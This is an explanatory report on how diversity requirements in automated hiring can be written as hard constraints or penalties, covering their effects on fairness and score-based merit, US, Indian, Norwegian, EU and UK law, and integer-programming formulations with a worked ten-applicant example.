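# Diversity Requirements in Automated Hiring: Hard Constraints, Penalties and Their Effects on Fairness and Merit

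## What a diversity requirement asks of a selection algorithm

Automated hiring is the use of software to sort, score or reject job applicants. A diversity requirement is a condition on the demographic make-up of the people the software puts forward, such as at least two women on a shortlist of five, or similar pass rates across ethnic groups. An employer or software vendor can write this condition into a selection algorithm as a hard constraint or a penalty. A hard constraint is a condition that every selection must satisfy, even if the people selected have lower scores as a result. A penalty is a term that the algorithm subtracts from its objective (the quantity it tries to maximize) when a selection or model departs from the diversity target, which discourages departures but still allows them. Computer scientists, occupational psychologists and lawyers have all worked on the problem, often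 using different words for the same things.

### From application to offer

A typical hiring process runs from application to score, shortlist, interview and offer. The pool is the set of applicants the algorithm chooses from, and it is often smaller than the number who applied because employers filter first. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, questioned employers about their recruitment software in 2025. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, and the software drops anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this as a decision, since the software applies a fixed rule without assessing the person, but the rule still determines who is left in the pool.

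At the next stage, the employers used software to score CVs and written applications, performance in games and psychometric tests, and answers to interview questions, including transcripts of video interviews. They used it mainly for jobs that attract very many applicants and for graduate or early-career posts, where CVs contain little information. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic conditions. With about 100 applications per place, most of the selection happens at this stage.

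*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines one such system, using records from the vendor pymetrics that cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the job from that of random profiles in its database. The model then gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, with a cut-off at 0.5 separating "recommend" from "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Each position received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for employers to read them all. Employers chose whom to interview and hire, and they typically rejected the people whom the model had not recommended.

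The software's main decision is which candidates to cut between scoring and interview, and employers do not always recognise this as a decision. In its *Introduction*, the ICO reports that it contacted 37 employers and concluded that 16 were probably letting software make decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers had thought this unlikely. The regulator had picked employers that seemed to use automation, so the proportion does not represent the whole economy. The problem was clearest at rejection, where a person may look closely at the candidates who go through and hardly at all at the rest. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO told employers that human review has to cover every candidate at a stage.

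American hiring managers report less reliance on automated decisions. Resume Genius, a résumé company, surveyed 1,500 of them in 2026 and found that 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes another of the company's surveys, in which only 6% said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The managers were describing their own practice, and the ICO's experience is a reason to think the 6% is too low.

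### Merit as a score

An applicant's score is the algorithm's estimate of how well they would do the job. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022), a survey of the computer science literature, describes the standard procedure: the algorithm sorts the candidates by score, selects the top *k*, where *k* is the number of places, and adds up their scores to get the utility of the selection. When people say that a diversity requirement reduces "merit", the measure available to an algorithm is usually this total. Zehlike and colleagues write that the score "is assumed to encode" a candidate's quality, and that assumption can be wrong.

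Validity is the correlation between scores and a later measure of job performance. It is 1 if scores track performance perfectly and 0 if they are no guide to it. In its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, accepts such a correlation as one kind of evidence that a test is related to the job (EEOC, 2024). Another is that the test's content is a fair sample of the work.

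A high pymetrics score meant that an applicant played the games as the client's current staff did. That is at best a proxy for doing the job well, and Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how good a proxy it was. Some scores are also unstable. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. It also found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones even though they lacked obvious information. An algorithm can still maximise the total of such scores, but a lower total does not necessarily mean worse employees.

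### Ten applicants for four places

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose ten people, six from group A and four from group B, apply for four places.

| Group | Scores | Selected on score alone | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 88, 85, 81, 78, 74 | 92, 88, 85 | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| B | 83, 76, 72, 65 | 83 | 1 of 4, or 25% |

The four highest scores are 92, 88, 85 and 83. They total 348, and one of the four people is from B.

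Sorting the applicants into two rows already requires a group label, which is an applicant's recorded or estimated sex, ethnicity, age group or similar trait. Employers often don't have this label. In the pymetrics data, just under 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask for this information.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one, here 25% over 50%, or 0.5. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages one group. The rule comes from the same 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent their withdrawal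 to the White House for review.

On its face the example fails the rule badly. But the EEOC also allows that a large gap may not count when it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues apply the usual test, which compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that chance alone would often produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A gap counts as significant when the absolute value of z is at least 1.96. For the ten applicants, p is 0.4 and z is about 0.8. Even with a ratio of 0.5, the sample is far too small to establish anything about the algorithm.

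The standardised group difference, *d*, is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores. Group A averages 83 and group B 74, and the standard deviation of the ten scores is about 7.6, so *d* is about 1.2. It can be calculated before anyone sets a cut-off, whereas the impact ratio also depends on the number of places. The same ten scores would give an impact ratio of 0 with one place to fill and 1 with ten places.

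Quality loss is the fall in total score, or in measured performance, caused by meeting the requirement. Zehlike and colleagues, who call it utility loss, give the example of a university that picks four applicants from a pool of four women and four men. The top four by score total 47 and include one woman. If two of the four must be women, a woman with a score of 8 replaces a man with a score of 10, the total drops to 45, and the quality loss is 2. Whether the lower total reflects a real loss to the university depends on the validity of the score.

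### Four different requirements

People use "diversity requirement" for at least four rules, and an algorithm has to do something different for each.

A floor is the smallest number or share of places that must go to a group. Legislatures set some floors, such as Norway's rule for company boards. Employers, or clients that recruit through an agency, set others as a matter of policy. The university in Zehlike and colleagues' example sets a floor when it matches the share of women among those it picks to their share among the applicants. It can also require the same balance at every point down the list, because it interviews people in ranked order and the places may be filled before it reaches those near the bottom.

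A limit on differences in selection rates caps how far apart the groups' rates may be. It doesn't reserve a fixed number of places, so the number a group needs depends on how many of its members apply. If forty people from group B had applied instead of four, selecting two would still meet a floor of two, but B's selection rate would be only 5%. Regulators set the benchmark for such limits, as the EEOC did with four-fifths, and vendors then apply them to their own products. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact.

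How well a limit of this kind works depends on how the pool is defined. Across all pymetrics positions together, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which is well within the rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues separately analyzed each position that had at least 30 applicants with a recorded race, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of those positions.

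A tie-break rule gives preference to the under-represented group when two applicants are equally good. Employers adopt such rules voluntarily where the law allows; Britain's Equality Act 2010 permits a version under certain conditions but does not require it. Choosing between exactly tied applicants involves no loss of quality. The rule's effect depends almost entirely on how finely the algorithm scores applicants. No two of the ten applicants in the example share a score, so a strict tie-break changes nothing. But if an algorithm reports only "recommend" or "do not recommend", about 1,400 people would be tied at the top for an average pymetrics position, and a tie-break could decide every place.

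A soft target is a figure that the employer aims for but may miss. The EEOC's guidelines refer to the "goals and timetables" in an employer's affirmative action programme, and the agency says it will consider the employer's progress towards them. Under the same guidelines, selection in such a programme should still be based on "ability or relative ability to do the work". Employers set these targets, though for decades the US government required federal contractors to do so under Executive Order 11246. A later order rescinded that requirement in 2025, according to the employers' association ASE.

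Either a hard constraint or a penalty can implement a diversity requirement, whether the requirement is a floor or a soft target. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design in which the requirement is a limit on the impact ratio, and the training procedure enforces it with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. Training uses the group label, but the finished model scores real applicants without it, because US law generally prohibits the use of race or sex in the prediction itself.

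### Two ideas of fairness

One idea of fairness is that a process should select people from each group at roughly similar rates. The other is that two applicants with the same qualifications should have the same chance, whatever their group.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for looking at outcomes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows says that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain, and that a screen should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Unequal selection rates between groups are often the only visible sign that it does not. The commission's current chair, Andrea Lucas, starts from the individual. In a June 2026 statement quoted by HR Dive (2026), Lucas said that every individual "is entitled to equal treatment under the law". On that view, no applicant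 is entitled to a particular selection rate for their group, and an employer who adjusts that rate has to disadvantage a particular person to do it.

The two conflict in the example of the ten applicants. A single cut-off at 83 treats everyone alike but selects 50% of A and 25% of B. Exactly equal rates would require selecting 2.4 people from A and 1.6 from B, which is impossible, and any move towards equal rates means selecting someone from B over someone from A with a higher score.

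The conflict also occurs with large numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that unless an ordinary model already satisfies the limit on adverse impact, a model trained to satisfy it will almost always have predictive bias, meaning that the same score corresponds to different expected performance in different groups. This is true even if none of the model's inputs has such bias. The adjustment can also hurt people it is meant to help. If the model is not given the group label, training pushes it to infer the label, and it may then give lower scores to minority candidates whose profiles resemble the majority's, who can be among the best qualified.

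The proof takes the measure of job performance as given, and much of the disagreement is about whether that measure is accurate. Suppose the employer's performance ratings, and so the scores, undervalue group B, and the B applicant with 76 would do as well in the job as an A applicant with 85. Moving the B applicant up then brings the groups' outcomes closer together and treats the two applicants alike, whereas it would treat them differently if the scores were accurate. Occupational psychologists call this tension the "validity-diversity dilemma", but *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (2020) describes effectiveness, fairness and lawfulness as goals that only sometimes conflict.

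### The requirement in two forms

Suppose the employer in the example wants two of the four places to go to group B. That is B's 40% share of the pool, rounded up to whole people. As a hard constraint, the instruction to the algorithm is:

Among all selections of four with at least two people from B, choose the one with the highest total score.

As a penalty, it is:

The algorithm chooses the set of four with the highest total score after subtracting λ for each place by which B falls short of two.

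The penalty weight, λ, is how much score the algorithm will give up to reduce the departure by one unit. Here the unit is one missing place, so with a λ of 5 the algorithm would give up to five points of score to fill one more place.

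## Checking what the law requires, permits and forbids

Before building a diversity requirement into hiring software, an employer needs to know whether the law where it is hiring requires, permits or forbids it. An Indian ministry must reserve a share of its posts for certain castes. A British company may prefer a woman to an equally qualified man but need not. An American company that set aside a fixed share of its ordinary vacancies for one race would very probably lose in court. It also often matters legally whether the software uses a group label when it picks people or only during training.

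### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main American statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of claim under it. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of one of those traits, and good intentions are no defence. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group more than another without adequate justification, and a rejected applicant who brings this claim does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

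The Supreme Court established the second kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was closely related to performance in the jobs, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court found the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

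Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 as a three-step test. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. In principle, a model trained to narrow the gap between groups could be that alternative if it predicts performance as well as the model in use.

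An employer can therefore face a disparate impact claim if its impact ratio is low, and a disparate treatment claim if it uses group labels to raise that ratio. One of Title VII's original provisions expressly states that the law does not require anyone to correct an imbalance through preferences.

The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, sex or the other listed traits. Congress was reacting to the US Employment Service, a public job-placement system, which in the 1980s had ranked job seekers against others of their own racial group and passed the resulting percentiles to employers.

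A floor can produce the same result as separate cut-offs. In the ten-applicant example, a floor of two places for group B leads the algorithm to select the applicants who scored 92 and 88 from A, and those who scored 83 and 76 from B. The A applicant with 85 loses a place to the B applicant with 76. A cut-off of 88 for A and 76 for B would pick the same four people. If A and B were racial groups and the scores came from a test, the employer would struggle to explain to a court why the 1991 ban did not apply. It is less clear whether an algorithm's rating of a CV counts as a "test".

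### Weber, Johnson and Ricci

Three Supreme Court decisions show how far American employers may go in deliberately considering group labels. The plan in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) was a hard constraint: Kaiser Aluminum and the union reserved half the places in a new training programme at a Louisiana plant for Black employees. Only 5 of the plant's 273 skilled craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white employee with more seniority than some of those chosen, sued and lost. The Court stressed that the plan addressed an obvious imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. No white worker was dismissed or shut out altogether, and the plan was to end once the share of Black craft workers approached their share of the local workforce.

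*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) involved a plan that worked more like a penalty than a hard constraint. Women held none of the 238 skilled craft jobs at a California county agency. The agency's plan reserved no posts, but it let managers consider sex as one factor when choosing among qualified candidates. The agency promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 at interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. The Court upheld the promotion, in effect allowing the agency to accept a score two points lower to move towards its target.

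*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) went the other way. New Haven gave firefighters promotion exams, and on the lieutenants' exam 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%) and 6 of 19 Black candidates did (32%), an impact ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, and candidates who had done well sued. The Court held, five to four, that discarding the results because of their racial pattern was disparate treatment, and that an employer could do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratio was not enough, because the exams were job-related and the city had no strong evidence that it had refused to adopt an equally valid alternative.

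Under *Ricci*, an employer cannot justify changing a screening algorithm's results just by showing that they fail the four-fifths rule. But the majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Much of the argument about training penalties depends on that passage.

### The changes of 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered a request from Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC. The answer, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's long-standing approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. Its central argument is that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so an employer who can be liable for effects alone will watch the racial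 outcome of each decision and adjust it. The government would then be causing private employers to discriminate by race, which the Constitution forbids the government to do itself.

The opinion reads the statutory provisions, which it does not declare void, as a way of detecting practices that are probably intentional discrimination, and it makes each of the three steps harder for the applicant. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and only those with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. The applicant has to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Any proposed alternative must serve the employer's purpose "just as well", including on cost, and if its effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's choice stands. On this reading, an employer could not be required to adopt a model that reduced the gap between groups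 with even a modest loss of quality.

The Office of Legal Counsel also criticized the EEOC's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. When a procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines expect the employer to show that it is valid, and they list 34 pieces of "essential" documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance. The office objected that this costs employers far more than the statute requires. That objection is reasonable for a small employer but weaker for a vendor that sells one scoring system to hundreds of clients, since the vendor should want to know whether its scores predict job performance.

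The office was no more favorable to affirmative action, meaning deliberate steps to raise the representation of a disadvantaged group. It suggested that later decisions had weakened *Weber* and *Johnson*, and argued that, at the least, an employer may use race only to remedy specific past discrimination. It also wrote that a more diverse workforce cannot count as a business necessity.

The EEOC then began to withdraw its own guidance. On 29 June it voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action and the related section of its compliance manual. According to the EEOC (2026), the guidelines conflicted with the text of Title VII and with Supreme Court decisions under which every individual has the same protection. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), the guidelines had allowed voluntary affirmative action plans only if the plans were temporary,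 flexible and narrowly tailored, and did not needlessly harm the employees they did not benefit.

The rescission took effect on 6 July. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence. Title VII preserves that defence for actions an employer took while the guidelines were in force, so employers lose it only for later decisions. The National Women's Law Center's *NWLC Reacts to EEOC Rescinding Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidelines* criticises the commission for voting without a public comment period, and predicts that confusion will deter employers from taking steps that are still lawful.

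The Uniform Guidelines are taking longer to remove. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the commission split the removal into two parts. It planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the interpretive part, which includes the four-fifths rule and the validation standards. That rule would take effect in January 2027. Ending the record-keeping duties first requires a proposal and a comment period. The latest reported step is the White House review that Law360 described in October. Agenda dates are estimates, so an employer should look for a published rule with an effective date before treating the guidelines as withdrawn.

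The federal government has already stopped applying the guidelines to its own hiring. OPM, its personnel agency, removed them from federal hiring regulations in an interim rule issued on 31 July, citing the June opinion. The rule still requires federal employment practices to be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

These changes also affect whether employers will have group labels to check. In June the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended its approval of the guidelines' record-keeping duties until June 2029, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advised federal contractors to keep asking applicants which groups they belong to. A month later the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting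 Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the commission considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and thinks collecting them may promote discrimination. The annual reports cover employees, so ending them would not in itself end the duty to keep records on applicants.

### The reply, and what the opinion binds

Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who have both chaired the EEOC, joined other former leaders of the agency in a rebuttal dated 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, since the 1964 text also covers practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also argue that the Supreme Court has long enforced both kinds of claim without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the Justice Department relies too heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*. They add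 that the department offers no evidence that employers respond to disparate impact law by making race-based decisions.

That last objection is central because the opinion's argument depends on how employers behave. In *Ricci*, an employer clearly did what the department fears, but one case does not show how common such decisions are, or how many employers respond instead by dropping a test that measures nothing useful.

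The former leaders also worry about software. They call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions, and they think the opinion would let employers use unvalidated screening tools. Burrows has since argued that existing civil rights law has to provide that check until Congress passes a law designed for AI, and that its disparate impact provisions protect qualified workers of all backgrounds. Supporters of the opinion think disparate impact law is the problem. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), welcomed the opinion for clearing the way for "a true meritocracy".

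Federal agencies customarily follow the Office of Legal Counsel, so the opinion affects what the EEOC investigates and what the Justice Department argues. Both had already stopped disparate impact enforcement after a 2025 executive order. The opinion does not amend Title VII, overrule *Griggs*, *Weber* or *Johnson*, or bind any court. Applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment. But lawsuits take years, and Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that courts were unlikely to reach disputes over current decisions before President Trump's term ends.

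The risk of lawsuits from white, male and other majority-group plaintiffs has also grown. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that they need no more proof of discrimination than anyone else, and EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas has encouraged white men to sue over diversity programmes.

Age discrimination falls under a different statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded disparate impact claims about age from its analysis. The best-known case against a vendor of hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, includes such a claim. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal court in California let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

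### Group labels in selection and in training

A quota and a penalty at selection both require every applicant's group label, because the algorithm cannot count the places missing for group B without knowing who belongs to B. In the United States, both are disparate treatment unless a plan like those in *Weber* or *Johnson* justifies them, so replacing a hard constraint with a penalty does not remove the legal problem. Both also fall under the 1991 ban if they alter test results.

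Moving the diversity requirement into training might avoid disparate treatment, and designers of training penalties say that it does. The finished model never sees an applicant's race or sex, so two applicants who give the same answers get the same score, and nobody adjusts scores afterwards.

Some case law supports them. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a New York county gave police candidates a 25-part exam but counted only nine parts, chosen to keep the exam valid while reducing its adverse impact. A federal appeals court found no disparate treatment and no breach of the 1991 ban, because the county scored everyone the same way. The court reasoned that wanting to reduce an exam's adverse impact is different from wanting to harm the candidates who benefited from the old one. The passage in *Ricci* about designing a test in advance also supports them, because engineers normally train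 a model before the applicants arrive.

The Office of Legal Counsel holds that identical scoring is not enough, because neutral actions, "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance", are intentional discrimination against members of the group that loses by them. A training penalty fits that description unusually well because the engineers have written the motive into the objective, whereas plaintiffs in most discrimination cases have to infer it from circumstances. The penalised model will also reject identifiable people whom the ordinary model would have passed. If the model learns to infer the missing label, as Zhang and colleagues warn, it is harder to claim that the label plays no part in scoring.

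The office cites two authorities for its sentence about neutral actions, but both are weak support for applying it to private hiring. One is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about drawing congressional districts, and the language the office takes from it concerns decisions by government. The other is Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about admissions to a Virginia high school. *Ricci* is a better authority. New Haven threw out everyone's test results, and the Court still found disparate treatment because of the city's reason for doing so.

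The 1991 Act, however, makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, as the opinion accepts. To comply, an employer must compare the racial effects of different procedures and sometimes choose one because its effects are more even. If every neutral step taken for that reason were intentional discrimination, the statute would require employers to break it. So the law must leave some room for choosing a less unequal model, at least when it predicts performance equally well.

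The Supreme Court has not ruled on training penalties. Under current case law, the safest approach is for engineers to apply the penalty before the vacancy opens, using past data, to find a model with similar validity and a smaller gap between groups. The legal risk rises if the penalty weight is high enough to cause a clear loss of quality, because the employer would then find it harder to argue that it was only looking for a better test. The risk also rises if the employer scores the live applicants, dislikes the pattern of results and retrains the model before deciding, which is close to what New Haven did.

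### Compulsory requirements elsewhere

India imposes hard constraints on public employment. Article 16(4) of its constitution permits the state to reserve posts for "any backward class of citizens" that the state considers inadequately represented, and government orders set fixed shares. When the central government recruits by nationwide open competition, it reserves 15% of posts for Scheduled Castes (communities once treated as untouchable), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes (indigenous communities), 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for poorer people outside those groups. Officials apply the shares with a roster, a numbered list that assigns each post to a category. A candidate from a reserved group who qualifies on the general standard, without any relaxation of the rules, takes an unreserved post.

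Software for this kind of recruitment has to use the group label in selection, and it cannot give a reserved place to someone outside the group just because they scored higher. The law also has to provide for cases where the constraint cannot be met, as India's 2016 disability statute explicitly does. Section 34 reserves at least 4% of the relevant vacancies for people with specified disabilities. If no suitable candidate applies, the employer carries the vacancy over to the next recruitment year. If there is still no suitable candidate, the employer may move the vacancy between types of disability, and it may appoint someone without a disability only after trying that.

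Norway's company law sets a minimum number of members of each sex for the boards of public limited companies. For boards of four to nine, it gives this minimum as a whole number, so no rounding is needed. A board of four or five must have at least two members of each sex, a board of six to eight at least three, and a board of nine at least four. On larger boards, each sex must hold at least 40% of the seats. A court can dissolve a company that does not comply.

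The EU's directive on company boards (2022/2381) gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill 40% of non-executive director posts, or 33% of all director posts, with members of the under-represented sex, depending on which target their country chose. A company that falls short must change how it selects candidates. Article 6 requires it to compare their qualifications using clear, neutral criteria set in advance, including at the shortlisting stage. When two candidates are equally qualified, it must give priority to the one from the under-represented sex, unless, in exceptional cases, weightier legal reasons favour the other. Unsuccessful candidates can ask to see the criteria and the comparison.

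In algorithmic terms, the directive combines a soft target with a compulsory tie-break. A company that follows the selection rules and still misses 40% has to report why and what it plans to do, but the directive does not require it to appoint a less qualified candidate. An engineer who coded the 40% as a hard constraint would impose a stricter rule than the directive does. Countries may keep stronger measures, so the company also has to check its own country's law.

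The EU's top court has been wary of anything beyond a tie-break in ordinary employment. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it considered a Swedish rule for university posts that preferred a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified one, unless the difference between them was too great. The court held that EU law did not allow this rule. A penalty at selection works in almost exactly the same way, because it allows a loss of quality up to some limit.

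Britain's optional tie-break has conditions that are hard to automate. Under section 159 of the Equality Act, the preferred candidate must come from an under-represented or disadvantaged group and be "as qualified as" the other. The preference must be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of treating that group more favourably. A tie-break that runs automatically on every vacancy looks a lot like a policy, so a person probably needs to decide each case. Employers also cannot create ties by scoring coarsely. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates who had passed its selection process as equal, then favoured under-represented groups among them. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled for Matthew Furlong, a rejected white heterosexual man, because it did not accept that all 127 were equally qualified. An employer that treated everyone a pymetrics model recommended as tied would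 be open to the same challenge.

Most rules written specifically for hiring software do not require a particular outcome. New York City requires an independent bias audit and publication of the impact ratios, but sets no minimum ratio. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, matters more for the choice between a hard constraint and a penalty because it deals with access to group labels. It lets developers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This may give a vendor a legal route to the labels it needs for a training penalty, but it does not permit an employer to use them when choosing between applicants.

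## Writing the requirement as a hard constraint

An instruction such as "choose the best four, with at least two from group B" becomes a mathematical problem once every applicant has a variable. Let xᵢ be 1 if the algorithm selects applicant *i* and 0 if it does not. Let sᵢ be that applicant's score and *k* the number of places. Each group has a floor, L, and a ceiling, U, which is the largest number of places the group may take. The algorithm then has to

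maximise Σ sᵢxᵢ (the total score of those selected)

subject to:

- Σ xᵢ = k (it fills every place)
- L ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ U, summing over the members of each group in turn
- xᵢ = 0 or 1 (it cannot select half a person)

Mathematicians call this an integer programme because the variables must be whole numbers. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017) studied the same form in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* for electing committees, where votes determine each candidate's score. A requirement with no ceiling sets U to *k*.

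A limit on differences in selection rates can also be written as a hard constraint, because the employer knows the size of each group before selecting anyone. With six applicants from group A and four from group B, the four-fifths rule requires B's selection rate (B's places divided by four) to be at least 0.8 times A's (A's places divided by six), and vice versa.

### Filling the floors first

If every applicant belongs to only one group, a simple algorithm can select applicants without special software. It first takes the highest-scoring members of each group until that group reaches its floor. It then fills the remaining places in order of score, skipping applicants whose group has reached its ceiling. Celis and colleagues prove that this gives the highest total score possible within the floors and ceilings. Nearly all the computing time is spent sorting the applicants, so even a very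 large pool is quick to process.

In the ten-applicant example with a floor of two for group B, the B applicants who scored 83 and 76 take the first two places, and the A applicants who scored 92 and 88 take the other two. The total score is 339, compared with 348 for selection on score alone, so the quality loss is 9.

A hard constraint of this kind also never selects a lower-scoring member of a group ahead of a higher-scoring member of the same group. Suppose a selection included the B applicant with 72 and left out the one with 76. Swapping them would raise the total by 4 without changing the number from each group, so the first selection cannot have been the best one. The constraint disadvantages the applicants from the other group who were closest to the cut-off.

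Rounding matters a lot when there are few places. Rounding group B's share up to two places lowers the selection's score by 9 points, while rounding it down to one would change nothing, because the selection on score alone already includes one person from B.

### When no selection qualifies

Now suppose the employer replaces the floor with the four-fifths rule. There are only five ways to divide four places between the groups:

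| Selected from B | Selected from A | B's selection rate | A's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 67% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

No possible selection reaches the required ratio of 0.8. Selecting one person from B leaves B's selection rate too far below A's, and selecting two leaves A's too far below B's. Meeting the rule would require selecting between 1.39 and 1.82 people from B, and there is no whole number in that range.

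A solver (a program for integer programmes and similar problems) reports that this problem is infeasible and returns no selection. It looks for the selection that comes closest to meeting the constraints only if an engineer has asked for it. Many solvers can also list a small set of conflicting constraints, which helps an engineer find the source of the problem but not decide which constraint to relax.

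Larger pools leave more room to satisfy the constraint. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, give figures for 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority, who compete for 30 places. Selecting four people from the minority gives an impact ratio of 0.62, five gives exactly 0.8 and six gives 1. Seven is also acceptable, but with eight the majority's selection rate falls below 0.8 times the minority's. The ratio of exactly 0.8 can cause a programming error, since computers store most fractions approximately and may calculate a value just below it. Multiplying out the fractions and comparing whole numbers avoids this.

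The same figures show how often the rule would interfere by chance. When the two groups have identical score distributions in the wider population, the minority's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the majority's in 24.2% of samples, and the majority's falls below four-fifths of the minority's in another 23%. A hard constraint that protected both groups would therefore change the selection in nearly half of such pools.

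An employer can make an infeasible problem feasible in several ways, the simplest of which is to change the number of places. If the example had five places, the algorithm could select three of the six A applicants and two of the four B applicants, so both selection rates would be 50%. The quality loss would be 5, because the B applicant with a score of 76 would be selected instead of the A applicant with 81.

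If a group has too few applicants to reach its floor, the algorithm can lower the floor to the number available. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (Aygün and Turhan, 2026) includes this adjustment in its definition of a valid selection. India's disability law is stricter and carries the vacancy over to the next year.

A third remedy is to widen the bounds. Celis and colleagues show that if each group's floor and ceiling are far enough below and above its share of the pool, even a random selection will probably satisfy them all. But their formula requires a large selection, about 1,660 places for four groups with bounds five percentage points either side of each group's share. An employer with ten vacancies can still widen the bounds but has to check whether that worked.

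*Diversity as Majorization* (2026) proposes a rule that gets as close to the diversity target as possible, so it still produces a selection when the pool can't meet the target in full. The rule first keeps only the selections whose mix of groups is as diverse as the pool allows, then picks the one with the highest-ranked people. No other selection does better on diversity or merit without doing worse on the other. In the paper's example, eight people of four types compete for six places. The fourth-ranked member of the largest type loses a place to a lower-ranked member of the second type because the largest type has filled its quota.

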